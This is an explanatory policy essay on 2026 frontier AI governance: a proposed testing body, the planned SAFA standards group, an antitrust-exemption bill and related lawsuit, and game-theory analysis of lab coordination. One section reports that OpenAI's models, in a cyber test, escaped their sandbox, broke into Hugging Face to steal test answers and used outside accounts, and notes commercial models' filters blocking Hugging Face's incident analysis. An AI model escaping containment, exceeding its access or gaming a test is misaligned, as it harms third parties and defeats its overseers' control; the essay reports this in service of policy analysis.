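In early summer 2026, the US government twice intervened in the release of frontier models without settled rules. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

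On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His version would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
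2. The developer voluntarily hands the model over for testing up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It also checks whether the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.
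5. After the release, the developer works with the body to deal with any serious flaws.

The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep some secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. Industry would provide most of the money, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

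Many of his rivals liked the idea. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported praise from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further and asked for a government agency that could block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft.

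FINRA is an imperfect model for this. Hassabis mainly wanted a body that would check new AI models before release, but FINRA does little to approve new investment products, as TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* points out. FINRA also relies on the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them, so a large broker can't simply leave as X left GIFCT. The fourth step in Hassabis's plan would need similar legal backing.

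### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two days after Hassabis published his proposal, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system carried out the attack from start to finish. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

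On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The company had been measuring how well several models, including an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks, and had removed some of the usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke in to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI later found that the models had also used a small number of accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no evidence that OpenAI's models had tampered with its public models, and its chief executive did not think OpenAI had meant any harm.

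OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated together, and OpenAI also brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. But they had to improvise this cooperation after the attack. Hugging Face was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the sharing agreement did not cover it. If a common rule had required labs to report such incidents, Hugging Face might have learned sooner who the attacker was.

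Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused alone, so it needed no agreement with competitors.

### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei (2026) cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a much wider argument for slowing down, as one of two reasons he had changed his mind about the speed of progress. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the whole internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

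He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

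Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. Outside evaluators would also make the second step easier, because labs would not have to take their competitors' word that they had slowed down. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed his call for a slower pace.

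The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the labs had begun discussions before the essay appeared on 12 September. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

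### The stalled White House plan

The labs originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but people close to the administration and some of the industry's best-known executives had been resisting new rules for months. In May, the White House shelved an executive order on powerful AI models after Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks argued against it, Semafor reported.

Over the summer, officials considered a private testing organisation similar to one Hassabis had suggested, and a private, voluntary scheme modelled on American film ratings. Sacks preferred the ratings scheme and compared the testing body to a vehicle licensing office, with AI models waiting in line for their test.

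Zuckerberg spoke to President Trump about the testing body in the week of 17 August. According to TNW, Politico's sources disagreed about what he said. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg had opposed the plan, while another source said he had asked only that the people appointed to the body share Trump's preference for light regulation.

The administration drafted an order to set up a public-private body, but never issued it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both are probably right because, according to Semafor, the executives had succeeded in May by appealing to officials who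 already wanted AI to advance faster.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This was much weaker pressure than the European threats of legislation that produced GIFCT. In mid-September Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "a hoax", so a lab that stayed out of a voluntary body had little to fear from him.

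### What SAFA would do

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 describes four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model is deployed;
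- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- deciding what qualifications independent auditors need.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not settled who could join. It expected the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, but SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became powerful enough.

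The group was also discussing possible leaders for SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of the people named had not yet been contacted.

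The two scientists know the subject well, but both could have conflicts of interest. METR already evaluates models, so Barnes might advise on qualifications that her organisation would have to meet. Christiano might advise on standards for OpenAI's models. After the Hydrolevel ruling, SAFA would need firm rules about who may take part in which decisions.

Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan notes that nobody has set out what powers SAFA would have. Without a law behind it, SAFA could announce that a model had failed a test or expel the lab that made it, but it could not keep the model off the market. It would have even less influence over Chinese labs. Hassabis wanted his rules to cover frontier models from any country, which would be possible if US law required models to pass the tests before being sold in the United States.

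SAFA is still a plan. As of early December 2026, it appears to have no publicly announced launch and no published charter, member list or standards.

### Objections to the plan

Meta and Nvidia object to slowing down. In an August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. Huang called predictions of disaster irresponsible and "not grounded on science" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Both companies have commercial reasons to want fast progress, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Meta is trying to catch up, but they may still be right about China.

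Amodei replied that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without giving up America's lead. Hassabis's 30 days are also an upper limit, and a lab could use some of that time for work it has to do before a release anyway. Nobody seems to have measured what labs would lose from a month's delay, or how many dangers they would find in a month of testing. Zuckerberg's company shares safety information through the Forum, so he does not oppose all cooperation.

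Other critics think a body run by the labs would be too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public worry, without solving the problem. The labs can fairly answer that they asked for federal oversight first. Lehane also said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, "Whatever we can get through", although a company can support a bill and still benefit if it never passes.

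Smaller developers have the opposite worry, that SAFA would be strong enough to shut them out. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to the largest companies setting them.

Even a standard written in good faith can make it harder for new companies to compete, because testing costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. If a full set of tests and audits costs $5 million, a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. A 30-day wait also does more harm to a company that is running out of money.

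A standard might also require a lab to be able to fix or withdraw a model if someone finds a serious flaw after its release. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because their leading models run on computers they control, but developers cannot recall an open model. The rule would therefore exclude every open model, however well it did on the other tests. There are real safety reasons for the rule, so it is hard to tell whether a lab that supports it is worried about safety or about cheaper competitors.

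The Hugging Face incident gives the open-model developers a good argument. When the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The team used an open model on its own computers instead. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, but a company in an emergency may not have time to apply for such access.

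Hassabis had tried to address some of these concerns in July. His plan exempted models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, let any organisation qualify as a frontier lab, and gave open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption would spare small companies most of the burden until one of them built a model good enough to threaten the leaders, when a barrier to entry would harm competition most. He also made these promises for a body under federal supervision, and the three labs have not publicly promised that SAFA will keep them.

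Smaller companies have also been left out recently. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish its framework for testing frontier models, and that only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed it. If SAFA publishes its standards and lets outsiders comment before they take effect, its process will be easier to defend than the government's.

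SAFA would also have a rival in the Open Secure AI Alliance. If the Alliance produced a credible standard of its own, a developer that SAFA excluded could adopt that standard instead. But labs could also choose whichever standard was easier to meet.

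## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI labs

While Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were planning SAFA in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI differed on whether they needed a change in antitrust law. Anthropic's Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support, and in his essay he asked Washington to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Three days later, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver and cited airlines as companies that already help one another on safety, according to Claims Journal.

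Both sides may be right, because they were talking about different things. A shared method for testing models probably needs no antitrust exemption, but Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress, which come close to an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

### Does antitrust law hold back safety work?

Supporters of an exemption say that fear of antitrust law already stops useful cooperation. According to Just Security, antitrust risk depends heavily on the facts of each case, so a lab's lawyers cannot give researchers general permission to call their counterparts at other labs. Each contact needs its own review, and a busy researcher may decide not to bother. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find this even harder.

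The best evidence that antitrust concerns limit cooperation between AI labs is the testimony of Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, where the labs hold these discussions. He said its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. The other evidence is weaker. Employees of leading labs say in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers are the problem. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious legal teams would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of different labs. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models because they feared regulators, but neither company had much commercial reason to show a rival an unreleased one.

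None of this evidence identifies a particular safety project that a lab dropped on legal advice. Such cases would be hard to find, since companies rarely publish the legal advice they receive. The labs have also coordinated a fair amount without an exemption. They signed the Forum's sharing agreement, tested each other's models and spent weeks planning SAFA. Three of them had reportedly begun working together to detect distillation, which Meserole described as a delicate subject.

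A lab that doesn't want to share its findings can also blame antitrust law. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, supports an exemption partly because companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

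Fear of antitrust law probably slows informal contact between researchers, but it is hard to say by how much. It is a much better explanation for why the labs have not agreed to a pause, because lawyers have good reason to worry about such an agreement.

### Can labs lawfully agree to pause?

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) replied that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against doing so.

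An effective pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to settle disputes. Each lab has to promise to stop, tell the others when a model fails a test, let them check that it has stopped and face some penalty if it cheats. But these features also prove that the labs have made an agreement and show what its terms are. Vaguer terms would leave a plaintiff with less evidence to bring to court, but would also give the labs less reason to trust one another.

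An explicit agreement to pause risks being condemned under the per se rule. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not customers. He doubts that this would reassure a company's chief lawyer, who has to consider years of litigation even if the labs might eventually win. Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to overcome the *Professional Engineers* ruling.

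OpenAI has already promised something similar. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead doubts that OpenAI will ever carry out the promise, because the charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be.

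### A lawsuit over public statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. According to The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs say the alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance.

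The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They argue the slowdown made subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because an executive can praise an essay without promising to follow it. Amodei said the companies still had to arrange limits on the pace of progress, and Lehane confirmed joint work on safety but not a slowdown. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would otherwise have been and how much the difference was worth to a subscriber.

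The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. A company that is unsure about the law may therefore decide it is safer not to ask for a waiver. The lawsuit supports the case for an exemption better than anonymous employees' remarks do, because it shows that plaintiffs will sue over executives' public statements alone.

### The guidelines nobody has replaced

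In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration, issued in 2000, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The guidelines did not discuss AI, but a cautious lawyer could cite them.

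When the agencies asked in February 2026 whether to write new guidelines, several organisations urged them to cover AI safety, including the research institute RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally favours less regulation. The comment from the Mercatus Center, where Alden Abbott works, asked for more certainty about four kinds of AI collaboration:

- joint research and development;
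- land, energy and computing facilities for data centres;
- technical standards, safety testing and compatibility between products;
- information sharing that supports technology for protecting privacy.

In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had issued no guidance on cooperation over AI security when Just Security published its article in the summer, and they appear to have issued none by early December.

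### What the bill says

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, numbered S. 5105. Two representatives, one from each party, introduced the House version, H.R. 9914. The bill would protect cooperation on six risks:

- **Foreign adversaries.** China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
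- **Weapons.** AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- **Infrastructure.** AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or on public health and safety.
- **Loss of oversight.** AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, users, auditors or the government to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
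- **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
- **Unauthorised access.** Someone copies a model, distils it or tampers with it, and this either creates a substantial risk of one of the other five dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

A risk counts if AI could cause it, so companies would not have to wait for an incident. Distillation by an American start-up would not count by itself, but it would if the distilled model created one of the other risks.

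For these risks, the bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. First, companies could share information or assistance in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend another its engineers. Second, companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before starting a restriction, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the restriction's scope.

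OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so labs might reasonably agree, for safety, not to run similar tests until they can contain the models better.

Under both clauses, reducing the risk must be the companies' "exclusive purpose", which the bill defines as allowing other purposes to play no more than an insubstantial part. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so someone can still sue the companies, which must then show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for this purpose. Because the defence depends on their motives, a judge could seldom dismiss the case before the companies had handed over their internal emails.

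The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their motives, or if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

### The missing ban on dividing markets

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. But the bill's text applies this ban only to the exchange clause, not to the delay clause.

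This matters little for price-fixing, because the delay clause protects only agreements to delay or limit AI, and a separate agreement on prices would fall outside it. Dividing up customers is a more realistic problem. Three labs might agree to limit a risky model's use so that one offers it only to hospitals, another only to banks and the third only to universities. They could describe this as a safety restriction, but each would also have a group of customers to itself. The delay clause would let a plaintiff challenge the labs' motives, but it has no rule against dividing markets.

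The drafters may have left out the ban because it forbids conduct that resembles a joint delay, and a court might have read it as cancelling the clause. They could solve this by adding a sentence that allows joint delays but not agreements about prices or which customers each company may serve.

The 2026 bill also excludes fewer subjects from protection than its model, the 2015 Act on cybersecurity information. The Act expressly denies protection to exchanges about future competitive planning, but the bill excludes only exchanges of price and cost information. Release dates are therefore not an excluded subject, though labs that discussed them would still have to show a security purpose.

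The delay clause also has no time limit or waiting period, and a delay would not need the department's approval. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why several models were late. There are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret, but the department could still announce that a delay exists and when it will end.

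### Sharing a dangerous finding

Suppose Lab A discovers that its new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The lab wants to warn Labs B and C, whose models may have the same ability.

Sharing the finding is probably lawful already. A court would most likely apply the rule of reason, and technical details about a virus do little to help anyone raise prices. The bill would make its legality much clearer, because the finding falls under the weapons risk and the exchange clause requires no notice. A researcher at Lab A could therefore call Labs B and C the same afternoon.

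Lab B would need internal controls, such as letting only its safety team see the details. If it used the details to build a better biology assistant, it would lose its exemption, but Lab A would keep its own.

The call becomes riskier if Lab A adds that it will hold its model back until July. That might be useful safety information, but if the other two reply that they will also wait, the three labs have probably agreed on a delay and need to notify the Justice Department before starting it.

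### Delaying a release by three months

Under current law, if the labs agreed in March not to release a model with this ability before 1 July, they would risk condemnation under the per se rule and possibly criminal charges.

Under the bill, the labs would send the department a notice and could begin the delay immediately. Customers could still sue, but the labs would owe nothing if they proved their defence. If they failed to prove it, and a court found that the delay had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each for three months, the labs would owe $450 million, triple the subscribers' $150 million loss.

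The proof would be easiest for a lab that had a finished model and lost sales by waiting. It would be harder for Lab C if its model could not have been released before July anyway. Lab C would have lost no sales while the agreement stopped its rivals from getting ahead, so even one email from its sales department welcoming the news could hurt its case. The labs would be wise to have outside evaluators record what each model could do, when it was otherwise ready for release and what the extra time was for.

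The Attorney General might also argue that the delay made the country less safe by letting Chinese labs catch up. Since dangerous AI in Chinese hands is one of the six risks, a court would have to weigh that risk against the virus. An administration that disliked slowdowns could use this argument against almost any joint delay, although it would need evidence to persuade the court.

### The case for an exemption

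Supporters of an exemption have a good argument against relying on labs to act alone. Just Security gives the example of a lab that at first offers a powerful new model only to trusted partners, to make it harder for Chinese companies to distil. This achieves little if a rival sells a similar model to everyone, because the Chinese companies can distil that one instead.

Meserole testified that America's lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber abilities between closed models and models anyone can download had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. These estimates measure slightly different things, but both suggest a small and shrinking gap, and neither shows how much a joint delay would help.

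Government testing raises the same problem. Developers can already volunteer to give the government 30 days to examine a model before release. If three labs each wanted to give it 90 days, each might still refuse for fear that the other two would release first. They could solve this by agreeing on 90 days, but that would be an agreement to delay their releases.

The bill's supporters include Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google is the only frontier lab among the endorsers that Schiff's office lists. The supporters quoted by the two senators' offices mostly discuss sharing information and resisting China, and none mentions joint delays. Their endorsements are therefore good evidence of broad support for the exchange clause, but only weak evidence that this support extends to the delay clause.

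### The case against

On 15 September, Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's view, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that expensive safety rules could keep new companies out of the market, and that an exemption could then let the remaining ones compete less. He had earlier voted to keep the 2000 guidelines, so he may still be open to guidance.

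Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar criticism from the administration. Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (2026) reports that two Republican senators attacked the idea of an exemption on the same day as Ferguson did.

Critics of large technology companies reached much the same conclusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. If labs can already hold those talks, an exemption would mainly protect agreements that the law now forbids. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, wants Congress to help regulate AI and regards self-regulation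 by large technology companies as "a proven failure".

Even information sharing has critics. An article in ProMarket, an online publication about competition, warns that the 40 firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could secure their systems before competitors outside the project. The article adds that courts might see this as a joint refusal to deal, even though Anthropic alone chose the participants. The bill would let companies choose whom they share protected information with, but an excluded company could cite the bill's ban on boycotts to argue against its exclusion.

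The strength of these objections depends on which clause they concern. Ferguson was responding to calls for a slowdown, and his argument is much weaker against a phone call about a virus. The bill also does not require anyone to pass a test before selling a model, so it creates no direct barrier to entry. But Congress could pass an exemption now and a costly testing law later, and smaller companies would then face the combination he described.

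### What antitrust experts prefer

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower or coordinated release of new abilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One expert wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought a standards body could work within existing law.

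The experts preferred guidance partly because the agencies can easily change or withdraw it as AI develops, whereas Congress is slow to correct a bad law. One of them still preferred guidance to an exemption but, citing *Professional Engineers*, doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to accept less competition in exchange for greater safety.

The Chamber chose the experts and does not say how many answered, so their answers are not a survey of the profession. They are still useful evidence because the experts come from across the political spectrum and were considering the hardest case, a coordinated release.

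Guidance would probably be enough to make labs comfortable with most information sharing. It would give them much less protection for a joint delay, because consumers like the *Buist* plaintiffs could still sue and win.

Felstead suggests a middle option between guidance and a full exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act now excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could amend it to cover restrictions tied to a demonstrated risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

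In the earlier example, the Act's limit on damages would reduce the labs' worst outcome from $450 million to $150 million, and the public would know about the agreement. But the labs could still lose even if their motives were entirely good, since a court applying the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Congress would have to tell courts to consider it. The bill protects well-meaning labs better than Felstead's amendment does, but the amendment gives everyone else more protection against labs that only claim to mean well.

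Felstead also proposes an exemption for sharing AI safety information, modelled on the 2015 Act, and suggests that the Justice Department invite labs to request business review letters. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model reaches a specified danger level. This would avoid the antitrust problem and also stop developers that preferred to keep going. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.

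### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, so members often attach proposals that might not pass alone. On 15 September Claims Journal, reprinting a Bloomberg report, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the AI exemption was now part of this bill. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in Gold's headline suggests that the exemption may not have survived the negotiations.

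The defence bill has also faced disputes unrelated to the exemption. Senate Democrats blocked it in the summer over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology shared with Israel, as Ioanes reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026).

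As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed the exemption, either in the defence bill or separately. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not protect the labs under EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect the European market, regardless of where the companies are based. The European Commission might treat an agreement to slow AI as harmful by its nature, as it treated the AdBlue agreement.

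Joint testing would be easier to defend. Felstead cites the EU's view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Two labs with different testing methods could plausibly claim to do this.

To defend an agreement to delay, the labs would have to rely on the exemption in Article 101 for agreements that promote progress. They could argue that a serious accident would set the whole technology back, but they would also have to explain why each lab could not have waited on its own. No European authority appears to have said publicly whether it would accept such an argument.

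## Which AI safety tasks resemble which case

Even where competition law is no obstacle to joint safety work, a lab will cooperate only if it expects its rivals to do the same. The six older cases differ widely in how hard it was to arrange this cooperation.

| Case | Pressure | Time to a working system | Cost to each firm | Enforcer | Visibility of cheating | Antitrust handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
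| Exposure notification | Pandemic | Two months | Staff time | Apple and Google, by approving apps | High for incompatible phones, low for privacy faults | No known request; agencies had just issued guidance |
| Passkeys | Fraud, but no deadline | Ten years | Staff time, free patent licences | None for adoption | High, because logins fail | Membership rules |
| Certificate logs | DigiNotar break-in | Three years to the first requirement, over six to cover all new certificates | Running logs, exposing mistakes | Browser makers | High | Each browser maker decided alone |
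| Flaw disclosure | Attackers | 99 days (DNS), 216 days (Meltdown and Spectre) | Holding back a finished fix | Exclusion from later warnings; Google's deadline | High for early publication, low for quiet leaks | 2014 statement, 2015 Act |
| Terrorist-content database | Threats of European laws | Announced December 2016, in use by March 2019 | Reviewers' time | None | Low, because outsiders cannot inspect it | Each member decides what to remove |
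| Car exhaust controls | Smog, then legislation | Four years for the crankcase valve | About $10 a car for the valve | Fear of the other car makers | High, because anyone can inspect a car | None beforehand; a US settlement and EU fines |

The most urgent projects generally went faster, but none of these companies stopped selling its main product while it cooperated.

### Five conditions for cooperation

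Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- **Trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared gain:** all of them do well if they all cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a company that cheats while the others cooperate gains little.
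- **Shared loss:** all of them do badly if nobody cooperates.

The scores below are rough judgements of how far each condition held. For the certificate logs, the scores apply to the certificate authorities, which had to publish their own mistakes.

| Case | Trust | Shared gain | Low exposure | Low advantage | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure notification | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
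| Passkeys | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Some |
| Certificate logs | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Flaw disclosure | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| Terrorist-content database | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Car makers' alleged agreement to hold back | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Coordinated delay by AI labs | Weak | Disputed | Weak | Weak | Disputed |

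The certificate logs have the worst scores of the older cases, yet nearly every certificate authority complies. Chrome made up for the weak conditions by rejecting unlogged certificates. A project with a low score can therefore still succeed, but it probably needs an enforcer.

The car makers score well on the five conditions, although what they allegedly agreed on was bad for everyone else. The conditions help predict whether companies will cooperate, but not whether the public will benefit. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about price wars, which are a collective-action problem for sellers but good for customers.

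A coordinated delay scores badly on trust, partly because a call for one failed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### Why a standard lasts and a slowdown may not

A simple game with two firms brings out the main difference between adopting a standard and slowing down. Higher numbers are better for the firm that gets them:

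| What the firms do | Payoffs for a shared standard | Payoffs for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one cooperates | 0 for that firm, 1 for the other | 0 for that firm, 5 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | 1 each | 1 each |

The games differ only in what a firm gets if it refuses to cooperate while the other firm cooperates. It gets 1 with a shared standard, because its product works with nobody else's, and 5 with a slowdown, because it can take its rival's customers.

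Adopting the standard is a coordination game. If both firms have adopted it, either would lose by leaving, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1. But if neither has adopted it, neither wants to go first, which was roughly the situation with passkeys in 2016.

Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much trust a firm needs. If *p* is the probability that the other firm will cooperate, cooperating pays when

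*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff for cooperating alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff for cheating alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if neither cooperates).

For the standard, this gives 3*p* > 1, so a firm should adopt it if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. For the slowdown, it gives 3*p* > 1 + 4*p*, which is impossible. The slowdown is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a single round, even complete trust does not help, because a firm certain that its rival will wait can still get 5 by racing.

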